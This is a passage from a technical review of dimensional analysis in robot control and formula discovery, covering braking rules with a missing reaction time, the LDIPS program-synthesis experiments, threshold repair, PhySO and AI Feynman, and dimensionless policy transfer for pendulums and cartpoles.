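Changing the threshold doesn't fix the rule at every speed. Lowering it to 1.00 makes the rule right at 10 m/s, but at 30 m/s the vehicle then brakes too early, 180 m from an obstacle, and at 5 m/s it still brakes too late, at 5 m when it needs 7.5 m. Replacing the threshold with a more complex function of v²/(ad) doesn't help either. The vehicle must brake at 10 m/s with an obstacle 15 m ahead, but it can carry on for now at 30 m/s with an obstacle 135 m ahead. Since v²/(ad) is 1.33 in both cases, any function of it, including a neural network of any size, gives the same output for both and gets one wrong.

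A network that receives the raw values of v and d can get both right because its weights can absorb the missing second, even if nobody knows about it. The dimension rule limits which policies can be expressed. If the list of inputs is complete, the rule removes only policies that depend on an arbitrary choice of units, but if the list is incomplete, it can remove the correct policy.

Sonin shows how badly omitting a quantity can distort the result, using the example of an elastic ball that hits a wall and leaves a round imprint. If we leave out the ball's stiffness, the analysis implies that the imprint's size relative to the ball doesn't depend on the ball's speed. When in doubt, it is better to include a quantity, because an unnecessary one does far less harm. If we add gravity to the ball problem, for example, we get one more dimensionless group, and experiments can later show that this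 group has no noticeable effect.

A quantity that never varies, such as a 1 s delay shared by every vehicle in a fleet, is especially easy to leave off the list of inputs. Sonin gives the example of a cable towed behind a ship. The density and viscosity of seawater are practically the same on every voyage, but the drag depends on them, and without them the remaining quantities cannot be combined into a dimensionally consistent formula for force.

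In that case the dimensions reveal the gap. Bridgman gives a similar example, the time two bodies take to orbit each other. Their masses and the distance between them can't be combined into a time, so something must be missing, namely the gravitational constant. In the braking problem, the dimensions don't reveal a gap, because v, a and d do form a group. Bridgman feared that in this situation someone would overlook a constant and "not know it until a Quebec bridge falls down", a reference to a bridge that had collapsed twice during construction.

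Villar and colleagues apply their method to the light that a hot body gives off at each wavelength. The wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k (which relates temperature to energy) can't be combined into a dimensionless group, so the only dimensionally consistent formula is a fixed number times ckT/λ⁴. This formula fits the measurements very well at long wavelengths but fails at short ones. Max Planck found the correct law around 1900 by introducing a new constant with the dimension of energy times time. Villar and colleagues say their method can't discover such a constant, though other researchers have worked on learning dimensional structure from data.

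An engineer can at least detect from data that a constant is missing. If v, a and d were enough, the last column of the braking table would show the same number three times. Sonin recommends this kind of check, in which all measurements should fall on one curve when plotted against the groups. The engineer could also subtract v²/(2a) from the right distances. This leaves 10, 20 and 30 m, which is exactly 1 s times the speed, so the missing constant is a time of 1 s. Both checks need data from several speeds, because demonstrations at 20 m/s alone would fit the faulty rule perfectly.

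### Listing the constant and choosing the groups

The remedy is to add the reaction time r to the inputs. Four quantities with two independent dimensions leave two groups, for instance vr/d and v²/(ad). The correct rule becomes: brake when

vr/d + ½ · v²/(ad) > 1.

The first term is the fraction of the distance that the vehicle covers before the brakes act, and the second is the fraction it needs for braking. When they add up to more than 1, the vehicle should brake. If a new brake system cuts the delay to half a second, an engineer can correct the rule by changing r, whereas a network that learned the old delay in its weights would need new data.

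These aren't the only possible groups. Girard notes that the choice is not unique, since it depends on which quantities one picks to scale the others. Any of the following pairs will do:

| Groups | Correct rule: brake when |
| --- | --- |
| vr/d and v²/(ad) | vr/d + ½ · v²/(ad) > 1 |
| v/(ar) and d/(ar²) | v/(ar) + ½ · (v/(ar))² > d/(ar²) |
| ar/v and v²/(ad) | (ar/v + ½) · v²/(ad) > 1 |

Each pair can be calculated from any other. For example, multiplying the two groups in the last row gives vr/d. So for positive inputs, the choice of pair doesn't change which policies are possible, but it does affect how easy they are to learn and read. In the first row, the boundary between braking and carrying on is a straight line, which the simplest learning methods can fit, while in the second row it is a curve.

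Some choices of dimensionless group also discard information or produce extreme values. Squaring the speed in v²/(ad) removes its sign, so a policy given only this group can't distinguish a vehicle approaching an obstacle from one backing away. The same group grows without limit as d approaches zero, which gives a network an awkward input when the decision matters most. When someone reuses a policy in a context that isn't quite similar, the choice also determines which differences the scaling corrects. Pascoa and colleagues scaled lengths in a simulated running robot by the length of a leg segment, so their scaling did not adjust for a change in body length alone.

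The second pair in the table uses only the context quantities a and r for scaling, which puts the problem into Girard's form. No dimensionless quantity is left to describe the context, so all vehicles that obey this simple physics share one dimensionless policy. At 20 m/s, a car with a = 5 m/s² and r = 1 s should brake 60 m from an obstacle, and a truck with a = 2.5 m/s² and r = 2 s should brake at 120 m. For both vehicles, v/(ar) is 4 and d/(ar²) is 12.

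For a single vehicle, though, any function of speed and distance can be written in a dimensionally consistent form. With a and r fixed at 5 m/s² and 1 s, the two groups are just the speed and the distance, each divided by 5. For example, "brake when d is below 40 m" can be written as "brake when d is below 8ar²". Sonin proves that, in general, holding some quantities fixed reduces the number of groups only if those quantities are not all dimensionally independent of one another. Since a and r are independent, fixing them leaves the number of groups unchanged.

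The rule with 8ar² still makes a prediction about other vehicles, which is that one with brakes half as strong should wait until it is half as far away before braking. This is obviously wrong, and one test on a second vehicle would confirm it. But the rule yields this prediction only because a and r are real properties that differ between vehicles.

### When any constant is allowed

A dimension check rules out no networks if the learning algorithm may invent constants of any dimension. The algorithm can divide the speed by 1 m/s, the deceleration by 1 m/s² and the distance by 1 m, which gives pure numbers that any network may process. If the output needs a dimension, the algorithm multiplies it by one more constant. The resulting policy is even units equivariant, as long as anyone who changes the units also converts the constants.

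Bridgman made this argument more than a century ago. He imagines recording the tides in a harbor, with heights in feet and times in hours, and finding that the height is 5 sin(0.5066 t). As written, the formula works only in those units. It holds in every system of units if we multiply the height by one constant and the time by another, each with dimensions that cancel those of the quantity beside it. Bridgman concludes that the same device works for any equation that correctly describes measurements in one system. He then asks how dimensional analysis can be useful if such constants may appear beside every measured quantity.

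In ordinary machine learning, engineers often subtract from each input its average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation before training a network. If the input is a speed, its average and standard deviation are also speeds, so the result is dimensionless. A checker that accepts any constant, whatever its units, would therefore accept such a network unchanged, and the check would add no information about it.

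A single free constant can hide a mistake from a dimension checker. If brakes act at once, a vehicle's stopping distance is v²/(2a). A checker rejects a braking rule that omits the square, v/(2a) > d, but accepts it if the left side is multiplied by a constant k with the dimension of a speed. A learning algorithm with data from 20 m/s would set k to 20 m/s, which gives the right answer at that speed. At 30 m/s, the vehicle would start braking 60 m from the obstacle, although it needs 90 m to stop.

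Researchers in symbolic regression, where software searches for a formula that fits a set of data, have had to decide whether the constants in a formula may have units. *Symbolic Regression using Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Optimization* (2020) points out that if every term can have its own constant with units, dimensional analysis provides "essentially no information". Its software leaves the choice to the user. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a strict option, in which all constants are pure numbers and the search can build only dimensionally valid formulas.

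The strict option makes the check effective again, but it also brings back the problem of the missing constant. A search under that rule could find Planck's law only if someone had already included Planck's constant among the inputs. An earlier program, AI Feynman, handled this by supplying the physical constants it needed as inputs, with their values and units. That is reasonable for textbook physics, where the list of constants is known, but harder for a robot whose designers may not know about every delay in its brakes.

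One intermediate rule allows free constants only as thresholds, like the 150 and 100 in Holtz and colleagues' soccer policy. The condition v + d > k is still illegal for every k, because v and d have different dimensions and can't be added. But v/(2a) > k becomes legal, with k as a time, and so does d < k, with k as a distance. How much such a rule excludes depends on the rest of the language.

Another option is to let the algorithm use a dimensional constant only if someone has declared it as a named quantity with a source, such as "brake delay, 1 s, measured on this vehicle". The reaction time passes that test, but the k of 20 m/s fails because it isn't the speed of anything and was chosen only to make the rule fit the data. A compiler can enforce the declaration, but a person has to judge whether the source is real.

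## Experiments that synthesize programs under dimension rules

When a policy's thresholds can have any dimension, only an experiment can show how much a dimension check excludes. Holtz and colleagues ran one in 2020 with soccer robots and simulated cars. Their method, layered dimension-informed program synthesis (LDIPS), writes a policy from demonstrations and discards dimensionally inconsistent formulas as it searches. They also ran LDIPS without the dimension rule, so their results can separate the effect of the types from the effect of using programs at all.

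### The policy language

An LDIPS policy is a chain of if-then-else statements that each return an action. A condition compares a feature, such as the distance to the ball, with a threshold. It can combine several comparisons with "and" or "or", and it can also refer to the robot's last action. A person can write part of the policy and leave any feature, threshold or condition blank for the search to fill in.

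Features are formulas built from the inputs. Each operator has a type that specifies what it accepts and returns:

| Operator | Accepts | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plus, minus | two quantities of the same dimension | a quantity of that dimension |
| times | any two scalars | a scalar whose exponents are the sum of theirs |
| norm | a vector | its length, with the same dimension |
| sine | a pure number | a pure number |

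The search can subtract the ball's position from the robot's and take the length of the result to get the distance between them. Products and quotients of scalars always pass the dimension check, and a threshold has the same dimension as its feature.

The dimension rules therefore allow a braking policy to use either "brake if d < k" or "brake if v²/(ad) > k". Demonstrations at a single speed and deceleration would fit both, and a search that starts with simple features would return the cruder rule, "brake if d < k".

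### From demonstrations to a soccer rule

LDIPS builds the soccer robot's policy in three layers:

1. The top layer sorts the demonstrations by pairs of actions. For the switch from going to the ball to kicking it, the positive examples are the moments when the demonstrator made that switch. The negative examples are the moments when the robot was going to the ball and the demonstrator chose something other than a kick. The layer then proposes a form for the condition, starting with the simplest, such as "some feature is below some threshold".
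2. The middle layer fills in the feature, trying every formula up to a set depth that passes the dimension rules.
3. The bottom layer uses a constraint solver to look for a threshold that makes the condition true on every positive example and false on every negative one. If there is none, the search goes back for another feature and, when the features run out, for a larger condition.

Suppose the demonstrator kicked when the ball was 110 and 140 mm away and did not kick when it was 160 and 900 mm away. The ball's speed was 0 and 80 mm/s for the kicks, and 40 and 300 mm/s otherwise. If the search tries speed first, the solver reports failure because no single threshold separates the two groups, and the search moves on. When it reaches the distance to the ball, any threshold above 140 and up to 160 mm works.

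LDIPS also drops a feature if it has the same value as an earlier one on every demonstration. For example, if all the recorded values of x are positive, LDIPS keeps only one of x and |x|. Holtz and colleagues call a feature's list of values its signature.

LDIPS found the kicking rule quoted earlier by using nine demonstrations to complete a person's outline. The rule limits distance to 150 and relative speed to 100. In the full policy, the robot also keeps kicking once it has started. Otherwise, it intercepts the ball if the ball's speed is above 100 and goes to the ball if not. LDIPS set all three thresholds and selected the ball's speed as the feature for intercepting.

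The same illustration shows a limit of the types. The demonstrations list positions such as −0.1 and 0.05, which make sense for a small robot only in meters, but the rule's threshold of 150 makes sense only in millimeters. If the rule were run on those positions, every ball would be closer than 150. LDIPS would still accept the rule because it records dimensions but not units.

### Programs compared with a recurrent network

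Holtz and colleagues tested LDIPS on three policies. The attacker tries to score, the deflector passes the ball to the attacker with one touch, and the passer is a car that overtakes slower traffic. LDIPS learned them from 10, 20 and 20 recorded runs, respectively. The researchers compared it with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. They tested each policy on between 4,800 and 12,000 simulated problems, depending on the task.

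| Policy | Attacker | Deflector | Passer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written reference | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| LDIPS | 87% | 81% | 74% |
| LDIPS without dimensions | 78% | 76% | 60% |
| Network, full training data | 78% | 70% | 55% |
| Network, same data as LDIPS | 25% | 38% | not reported |

The network did worse than LDIPS even with its full training data of 778,408 examples for the attacker and 440,385 for the deflector. Those are roughly 1,000 and 600 times the 750 examples that LDIPS used for each.

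Most of this saving in data comes from the program form rather than the dimensions. With 750 examples, the attacker network succeeds 25% of the time, a program found without dimensions 78%, and a program found with them 87%. For the deflector, the figures are 38%, 76% and 81%. Searching for a short program with a few thresholds therefore adds 53 points for the attacker and 38 for the deflector, while the dimension rule adds another 9 and 5.

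The network may also be a weak baseline. When Holtz and colleagues halved its training data to 389,204 examples, its success rate as an attacker fell from 78% to 32%. Such a large drop with that much data left suggests that a different network or training procedure could have done better.

A more basic problem is that the demonstrations came from the hand-written reference policies. For soccer, these were programs that had done well in RoboCup, an international robot competition. A programmer had already expressed the right behavior as thresholds on physically meaningful features, the same form LDIPS searched for, while the network had to approximate those sharp boundaries with smooth functions. If a human demonstrator acts inconsistently and partly on habit, there may be no short program that fits the demonstrations.

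Help from a person did not reliably improve the result. When LDIPS had only the thresholds left to fill in, the success rates were 75%, 85% and 70%. This was better than full synthesis for the deflector but 12 percentage points worse for the attacker.

### What the dimension rule removed

The clearest evidence about types comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Holtz and colleagues counted the features that the search generated up to depth three, which is deep enough to express the length of the difference between two positions, or v²/(ad).

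| Pruning | Attacker | Deflector | Passer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14,184 | 14,232 | 7,528 |
| Signatures only | 4,971 | 5,013 | 366 |
| Dimensions only | 696 | 696 | 1,230 |
| Both | 175 | 174 | 345 |

The dimension rule alone cuts the number of soccer features by a factor of about 20, although it can't reject any product or quotient of scalars. The reduction is larger when a condition needs more than one feature. There are about 100 million ways to choose two features from 14,184, but only 15,225 ways to choose two from 175. Without pruning, the search could not produce a policy.

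Pruning by dimensions alone gave the same success rates as pruning by both dimensions and signatures, while pruning by signatures alone lowered them to the 78, 76 and 60% in the earlier table. For soccer, a smaller search could explain the difference, since dimensions cut the number of remaining features by a factor of about 28.

That explanation doesn't work for the passer, because with signature pruning already on, the dimension rule reduced the features only from 366 to 345, yet success rose from 60% to 74%. More likely, a meaningless feature can fit a small set of demonstrations by accident. Suppose every demonstration involved a deceleration of 1 m/s². Then v and v·a have identical values, and a search that ignores dimensions may keep v·a and drop v as a duplicate. The resulting rule reproduces every demonstration but fails on a car with different brakes. LDIPS considers dimensions when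 it looks for duplicates, which should prevent this. Holtz and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is right, dimension rules protect against accidental fits as well as saving time, and they should matter most when demonstrations are few.

Each task has thousands of test problems, so luck in testing can't explain a gap of 14 points, but luck in the demonstrations might. A different set of twenty runs could lead the search to a different program, and Holtz and colleagues report only one success rate per task, without repeating the synthesis on other sets.

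### Repair by adjusting thresholds

LDIPS takes its repair step from an earlier method without dimension types, described in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (2018). Holtz, Guha and Biswas observe that a person watching a robot can often tell when it is doing the wrong thing and what it should do instead, without knowing which number in the code is wrong. The person marks a few such moments in the log of a run and gives the correct action for each. The software inserts the recorded sensor values into the policy, leaving only the thresholds unknown, and turns each correction into a condition on them. A constraint solver then looks for small threshold changes that satisfy as many corrections as possible.

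In the worked example, a robot keeps going to the ball when it should kick. The ball is 50 units away and 40 units to the side. To kick, the policy requires the distance to be below a maximum of 80 and the sideways offset to be below half that maximum, which is 40. The offset fails because it equals the limit, while all the other conditions hold. The solver raises the maximum from 80 to 80.5, which raises the offset limit to 40.25, and the robot kicks.

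An engineer can read this repair and see what might be wrong with it. The "half" is the sine of a 30° viewing angle, which is another parameter in the policy. The solver can't handle the sine of an unknown, so the software keeps the angle fixed. If the real fault was that the angle was too narrow, the repair changed the wrong number, and the robot will now also kick balls that are slightly too far ahead.

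The repair method itself adds quantities with different dimensions. The solver minimizes a penalty for unsatisfied corrections plus the sizes of all the adjustments, which in the worked example are an angle, a length and a time. A dimension checker applied to the repair software would have flagged this sum. Because of it, the solver's result can depend on the units. Suppose a robot may kick if the ball is within a set distance or if a set time has passed, and a correction requires either raising the distance threshold by 50 mm or lowering the time threshold by 1 s. With lengths in millimeters, the distance change adds 50 to the sum and the time change adds 1, so the solver changes the time. With lengths in meters, the distance change adds only 0.05, so the solver changes the distance. Dividing each adjustment by the threshold's old value would remove the dependence on units.

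The method still worked well in simulation, where two or three corrections raised success from 42 to 89% for an attacker, from 1 to 80% for a deflector and from 0 to 100% for a robot that docks with its charger. An expert who spent 30 minutes adjusting the same parameters reached 44, 65 and 0%. An exhaustive search over six of the attacker's parameters also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of processor time, compared with 10 milliseconds for the solver. The choice of corrections matters, however, because the attacker needed 23 to reach its best rate of 87% when Holtz and colleagues drew them at random from 40 simulated scenarios. On a real robot, five corrections in two rounds raised the attacker's success from about 25 to 85%, compared with 75% for a more complex attacker that the team had tuned for competition. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020), a longer account, adds tests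 on autonomous driving.

When Holtz and colleagues moved the LDIPS programs from the simulator to real robots, they applied a variant of this repair using ten demonstration runs.

| Policy | Attacker: simulated, real, repaired | Deflector: simulated, real, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written reference | 89%, 42%, 70% | 86%, 70%, 78% |
| LDIPS | 87%, 50%, 64% | 81%, 52%, 72% |
| Network | 78%, 48%, no repair | 70%, 16%, no repair |

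Before repair, the synthesized attacker was hardly better than the network on the real robot, so being a typed program was not enough to make the policy robust to the change. Repair then added 14 points for the attacker and 20 for the deflector.

But repair added 28 and 8 points for the reference programs, which people wrote without dimension-guided search. The average gain is about the same, 18 points against 17. Together with the 2018 results, this suggests that a policy is repairable because it has a few explicit thresholds that a solver can adjust. Dimensions could still help indirectly, because a threshold on a meaningful feature may need only a small shift when the friction or the ball changes, while a threshold on a coincidental feature may have no correct value. Repairing the programs that LDIPS found without dimensions would test this, but Holtz and colleagues report no such test.

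### Later systems

Adjusting thresholds can't fix a policy that lacks a condition it needs. In *Iterative Program Synthesis for Adaptable Social Navigation*, Holtz, Andrews and colleagues (2021) address this problem for a robot that moves among people in hallways. The software first identifies which conditions conflict with new demonstrations. It tries new thresholds for those conditions, and if that isn't enough, it extends them. It adds an "or" clause to a condition that is true too rarely and an "and" clause to one that is true too often, then searches for the content of the new clause under the dimension rules.

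Two policies learned from demonstrations that included no closed doors. In simulation, they succeeded only 2% and 7% of the time when a closed door was in the way. After demonstrations of waiting for the door, they succeeded 100% and 84% of the time. In ten trials per policy on a real robot, both improved from 0% to 100%. The repaired policy keeps its old conditions and gains a readable new one, so a person can review the change separately.

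People supplied the demonstrations in this study, so the results give some idea of how well short programs fit human behavior. A policy trained on polite driving agreed with 92% of its own demonstrations, and one trained on hurried driving agreed with 94%. But the polite policy also agreed with 81% of the hurried demonstrations, so part of that agreement doesn't depend on matching the driving style. The study didn't compare the policies with a neural network or with a version without dimensions.

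*Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents PLUNDER, a method for learning programs from noisy demonstrations that don't record which actions the demonstrator chose. PLUNDER alternates between guessing the actions and improving the program. In its programs, the probability of switching actions rises smoothly as a feature approaches a threshold. Dimension types again prune the search, and again no experiment tests the method without them.

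One PLUNDER policy closely resembles the braking rule. A car approaching a stop sign begins to slow down when its estimated stopping distance nears the distance to the sign. The program computes stopping distance with a named function. People supply such functions for each domain, so the search probably did not have to discover the v² term.

PLUNDER completed its tasks 90% of the time on average, 17 percentage points more than the best alternative. The alternatives included several neural networks. PLUNDER's lead was larger on the two tasks with human demonstrations, which weakens the objection that programs do well only when they imitate other programs. However, all the methods had few demonstrations, which favors programs. Xin and colleagues also tested LDIPS, giving it estimated action labels. Measured by the likelihood assigned to the demonstrated motions, LDIPS scored worse on average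 (−1.54) than a simple imitation network that also had access to action labels (−0.93).

The human demonstrations also made the programs longer. The policy for passing traffic grew from 96 elements with artificial demonstrations to 196 with human ones, and the policy for merging grew from 46 to 98. Every element is still legible and correctly typed, but a person has about twice as much to read.

In the newest systems, language models write the programs. *RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to write, test and refine a robot program from one video demonstration. *RESET* (2026) uses simulation to find the failing part of a readable program, revises that part and keeps the revision only if it does better on object layouts held back for testing. In *Pixel Code Policy* (2026), programs made from demonstrations succeeded in 84.7% of trials with real robots, compared with 41.7%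 for the neural policy π0.5.

These results support programs in general, but they weaken one reason for dimension rules. LDIPS needed the rules because it tried thousands of formulas blindly. A language model proposes far fewer, and most of them are probably sensible, so there is less to prune. The rules may also reject a formula that fits a few demonstrations by coincidence, whether it came from a blind search or a language model. Testing on new layouts, as RESET does, can also catch such a formula, but only if the layouts vary the quantity that exposes it.

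### Formula discovery with units

Researchers can measure the effect of units more easily in symbolic regression than in robot tasks, because they can generate data from a known formula and check whether the software recovers it exactly. Robot tasks seldom have a single correct policy, so success rates are the best available measure.

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) introduced the standard test, 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Its program recovered all 100, compared with 71 for earlier public software, and raised the success rate on a harder set from 15% to 90%. The program first combines the inputs into dimensionless groups. For the gravitational force between two bodies, this reduces nine inputs (the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates) to six ratios. The program also uses neural networks to look for symmetries and ways to split a problem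 into parts, so these results don't show how much dimensional analysis helped by itself. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) made the program much more robust to noise and had it select the most accurate formula at each level of complexity.

*Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) presents PhySO, which keeps the original quantities and applies the unit rules while it writes a formula. A recurrent network chooses one symbol at a time. Suppose it has written v₀ + x/□, where v₀ is a speed, x is a length and □ is still blank. The blank must be a time, so PhySO gives zero probability to a logarithm or to another length standing alone. In a product of two blanks, PhySO can't rule anything out yet, because the right side can make up for any dimension on the left. In one small example, with six available symbols and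 formulas of up to five symbols, the rules reduce 268 candidates for a velocity to 6.

The network also receives the required units as an input, so it can learn which symbols suit them. After each batch of 10,000 formulas, the program trains the network to produce more like the best 5%. Tenachi and colleagues tested these parts separately on six physics formulas, with five runs each:

| Choice of symbols | Forbidden symbols blocked | Exact recovery |
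| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that sees the units | yes | 100% |
| Network that doesn't see them | yes | 63% |
| Network that sees the units | no | 47% |
| Network that doesn't see them | no | 37% |
| Random | yes | 37% |
| Random | no | 23% |

Random choice under the unit rules did as well as a trained network without them. Showing the network the units helped even when the program did not block inconsistent formulas, so a learner can benefit from information about dimensions as well as from enforced rules. The 100% result includes one formula, out of six, that PhySO solved only after AI Feynman's software had split the data into two simpler problems.

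The rules can also lower the success rate. On a formula for the density of dark matter around a galaxy, both the network and random choice succeeded every time without unit rules. When the program blocked forbidden symbols but didn't show the network the units, the network's success rate fell to 40%. With the same blocking, random choice fell to 20%. Tenachi and colleagues explain that the problem is easy, and that such a restrictive rule can slow the search for a simple solution.

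PhySO partly addresses the problem of missing constants. Users must declare the units of any free constant, but if they don't know them, they can supply one constant for each input, with matching units. The program then combines these as needed, and in tests it recovered the gravitational constant and its units this way. This brings back Bridgman's difficulty in principle, because dividing every input by its own constant makes any formula legal. But each division also makes the formula longer. Adding a speed to a distance takes three symbols, while adding v/v₀ to d/d₀ takes seven, and PhySO favors formulas of about eight symbols and allows fewer than 35. The dimension rule therefore still makes the search less likely to choose the meaningless sum, although it no longer forbids it.

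Expression length also explains a disagreement about dimensionless groups. After AI Feynman's first step, its search can subtract a ratio of lengths from a ratio of masses, which Tenachi and colleagues object to. PhySO can produce the same difference, because both ratios are pure numbers, but it needs seven symbols. AI Feynman needs three, because each ratio is already a single input. The two methods therefore allow the same functions but differ in which ones are easy to find.

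PhySO recovered 58.5% of the Feynman equations exactly, compared with about 42% for Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR), which uses similar reinforcement learning without units. This comparison is less controlled than the ablation because the DSR figure comes from other researchers, who allowed DSR half as many candidate formulas as PhySO. With 10% noise in the data, PhySO recovered over 53%, while AI Feynman 2.0 recovered 0.7%. The benchmark also favors methods that use units, because its inputs include every constant of nature the equations need.

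Enforcing units makes less difference to how well a formula fits the data. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) compares programs on the same equations, using a fit score where 1 is perfect. PhySO scores 0.893 and DSR 0.873, while the paper's own program, which also enforces units, scores 0.924. Two programs that ignore units, Operon and GP-GOMEA, fit better still, though the best-fitting methods often produce formulas with hundreds of constants. The case for unit rules is therefore weak for someone who only needs predictions, but stronger for someone who needs to read the formula or rely on it outside the range of the data.

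Language models are also used in this field. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes existing systems for ignoring physical validity and adds physical constraints to the model's training during the search. In *Think like a Scientist*, Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) have an agent first work out properties such as symmetries, then use them to restrict conventional regression software. They report recovering the exact equation much more often than language models that guess equations directly from data.

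A search that enforces units at every step can still return a wrong formula that looks right. In the August 2026 comparison, one target was ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²), which gives the density of a charge moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light. The program's best candidate was ρ₀/cos(v/c), which is shorter and has the correct dimension. At v = 0.1c it differs from the target by about 0.002%, but at v = 0.9c it gives 1.61ρ₀ instead of 2.29ρ₀.

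## Experiments that train or reuse policies in dimensionless form

Dimensional analysis can help even when a policy is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Girard proved that two machines with the same dimensionless context share one optimal policy, whatever form it takes. Several teams have since tested this result on learned policies, some by scaling a trained policy to fit a new machine and others by training in dimensionless quantities from the start.

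### A wrapper around a finished policy

Pascoa and colleagues leave the trained policy as it is and put a wrapper, a few lines of arithmetic, around it. At each time step, the wrapper works as follows:

1. It makes the new machine's observations dimensionless, then converts them to the values the original machine would have in the same dimensionless situation.
2. It passes those values to the policy, which returns an action for the original machine.
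3. It makes that action dimensionless and converts it to an action for the new machine.

Let the original pendulum have mass m₀ and length l₀, and the new one mass m and length l, under the same gravity. If π is the original policy, the torque for the new pendulum is

(m·l)/(m₀·l₀) · π(angle, angular speed · √(l/l₀)).

The original pendulum in their simulations has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 2 m. Suppose the new one has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 8 m. Then √(8/2) is 2, so the wrapper doubles the angular speed. The factor in front is (2·8)/(1·2), so the wrapper multiplies the policy's torque by 8. If the large pendulum turns at 0.5 rad/s, the policy receives 1 rad/s, and if the policy returns 3 N·m, the motor applies 24 N·m. As in Girard's example, the 2 comes from the ratio of the pendulums' swing periods and the 8 from the ratio of the torques that gravity exerts on them.

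For the two pendulums to be similar, the motor's torque limit also has to rise from 8 to 64 N·m and the length of an attempt from 10 to 20 s, and the reward weights have to be converted.

In simulation, Pascoa and colleagues varied the mass, length and torque limit from a tenth to ten times their original values. They compared the scaled policy with the unchanged original. On similar pendulums the scaled policy was optimal, as the theorem predicts. On the others it was not optimal but generally did better than the unchanged policy. A stronger motor did not worsen either policy's performance, since the policy never uses the extra torque.

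They then trained a neural network in simulation and ran it on a real pendulum, a carbon tube with a sliding weight. They tried three masses, three lengths and three torque limits, and the scaled network again earned more reward over a wider range of contexts. This result is more persuasive than the simulated one because a real pendulum has friction, which is not among the listed context quantities. However, the lengths ranged only from 31 to 44 cm, so the correction to angular speed was never more than about 9%.

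The third test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with 17 observations and six joint torques. The policy was a published network that someone else had trained, which shows that the wrapper needs no access to training. When the whole robot changed size in proportion, the scaled network performed as well as it had on the original robot.

The wrapper did less well when only the body length changed, because it calculates all its conversion factors from the robot's total mass, the length of one leg segment and gravity. If the body gets longer and those three stay the same, every factor equals 1 and the wrapped policy is identical to the original. The robot then depends on the original policy's own tolerance, which is greater for a longer body than for a shorter one because a long body is less likely to flip over. Using body length as the reference would cause the same problem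 when only the legs changed, since this kind of wrapper corrects for changes of scale but not of proportions.

The comparison also favors the wrapper, which receives the new machine's mass and length while the unchanged policy receives neither. A harder test would compare the wrapper with a network trained on many machines, with their masses and lengths as extra inputs, but Pascoa and colleagues do not report such a test. Even if that network did equally well, the wrapper would still have the advantage of needing only one training machine.

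### Training in dimensionless quantities

The alternative is to build the conversion into training, as Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) do in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and a rule for what happens next. In the dimensionless version, the policy takes dimensionless states and returns dimensionless actions. The training method first learns a model of how the machine moves, then uses that model to improve the policy. Both steps use dimensionless quantities.

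Charvet and colleagues trained dimensionless and ordinary controllers on a single pendulum and a single cartpole, a cart that must move to keep a pole upright on top of it. They then changed the mass and length and measured success rates over 100 episodes. The dimensionless controllers worked over a larger range of masses and lengths than the ordinary ones. The gain was smaller for the pendulum, where the ordinary controller already worked over a wide range.

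Their definition of success is loose. An episode counts as successful if the machine is nearly motionless at the end, so a pendulum hanging straight down would count. They also measured the region in which the reward stays above a set fraction of the best achievable, and this measure supports the same conclusion.

Charvet and colleagues say the main weakness is that someone has to measure the context while the controller is in use. The wrapper has the same weakness. If an operator enters the 2 kg pendulum as 2.4 kg, every torque comes out 20% too large, and a dimension check can't detect the error.

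### Mistakes in the conversions

People usually work out the dimensionless groups by hand, and they make mistakes. For a pole of length L, Charvet and colleagues print the group for angular speed as the angular speed times √(g/L). A checker would reject it:

| Expression | Exponents of [length, time, mass] |
| --- | --- |
| angular speed | [0, -1, 0] |
| √(g/L) | [0, -1, 0] |
| angular speed · √(g/L), as printed | [0, -2, 0] |
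| √(L/g) | [0, 1, 0] |
| angular speed · √(L/g), corrected | [0, 0, 0] |

The mistake is a missing minus sign. The derivation in the appendix sets the exponent of g to 1, which requires an exponent of −2 on the angular speed, but the final formula has +2.

Tests on the training machine would not reveal this mistake. With one pole length and one value of gravity, both versions multiply the angular speed by a fixed number, so a policy can learn equally well from either. After transfer to a pole four times as long, the correct factor doubles and the printed one halves, so the policy receives a quarter of the value it should. The code link in the preprint is blanked out, so readers can't tell whether the experiments used the printed formula.

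The same appendix contains a mistake that a dimension checker would miss. It gives the pendulum's torque the dimensions of a force and divides it by mass times gravity. The result is dimensionless under that label, so the check passes. But a pendulum twice as long, with the same mass, needs twice the torque, and this formula would give both pendulums the same torque. If the torque were labeled correctly, the result would have the dimensions of a length, and the checker would reject it.

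Pascoa and colleagues also print a conversion whose dimensions don't cancel. They multiply one of the HalfCheetah reward weights, which has dimensions of time per length, by √(g/l³), and the result has dimensions of one over area. Their similar robots earned equal rewards, so this is probably only a misprint. All three mistakes are in papers by specialists in dimensional analysis, and a dimension checker would have caught two of them before publication.

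### Predictive control at different scales

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans at each step. It uses equations of motion to predict the next few steps, finds the inputs that minimize a cost function within the machine's limits, applies the first input and plans again. In *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write the equations, the cost function and the limits in dimensionless form, so that one controller fits every similar machine.

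Their first test used a cartpole that has to swing its pole up from below. The controller plans only five steps ahead, too few for this task, so a neural network gives it a target angle. Partway through training, the experimenters replaced the 0.8 m pole with one of 0.1 m or 5 m. The ordinary controller practically had to start again, but the dimensionless one kept improving, so experience with one size remained useful for another.

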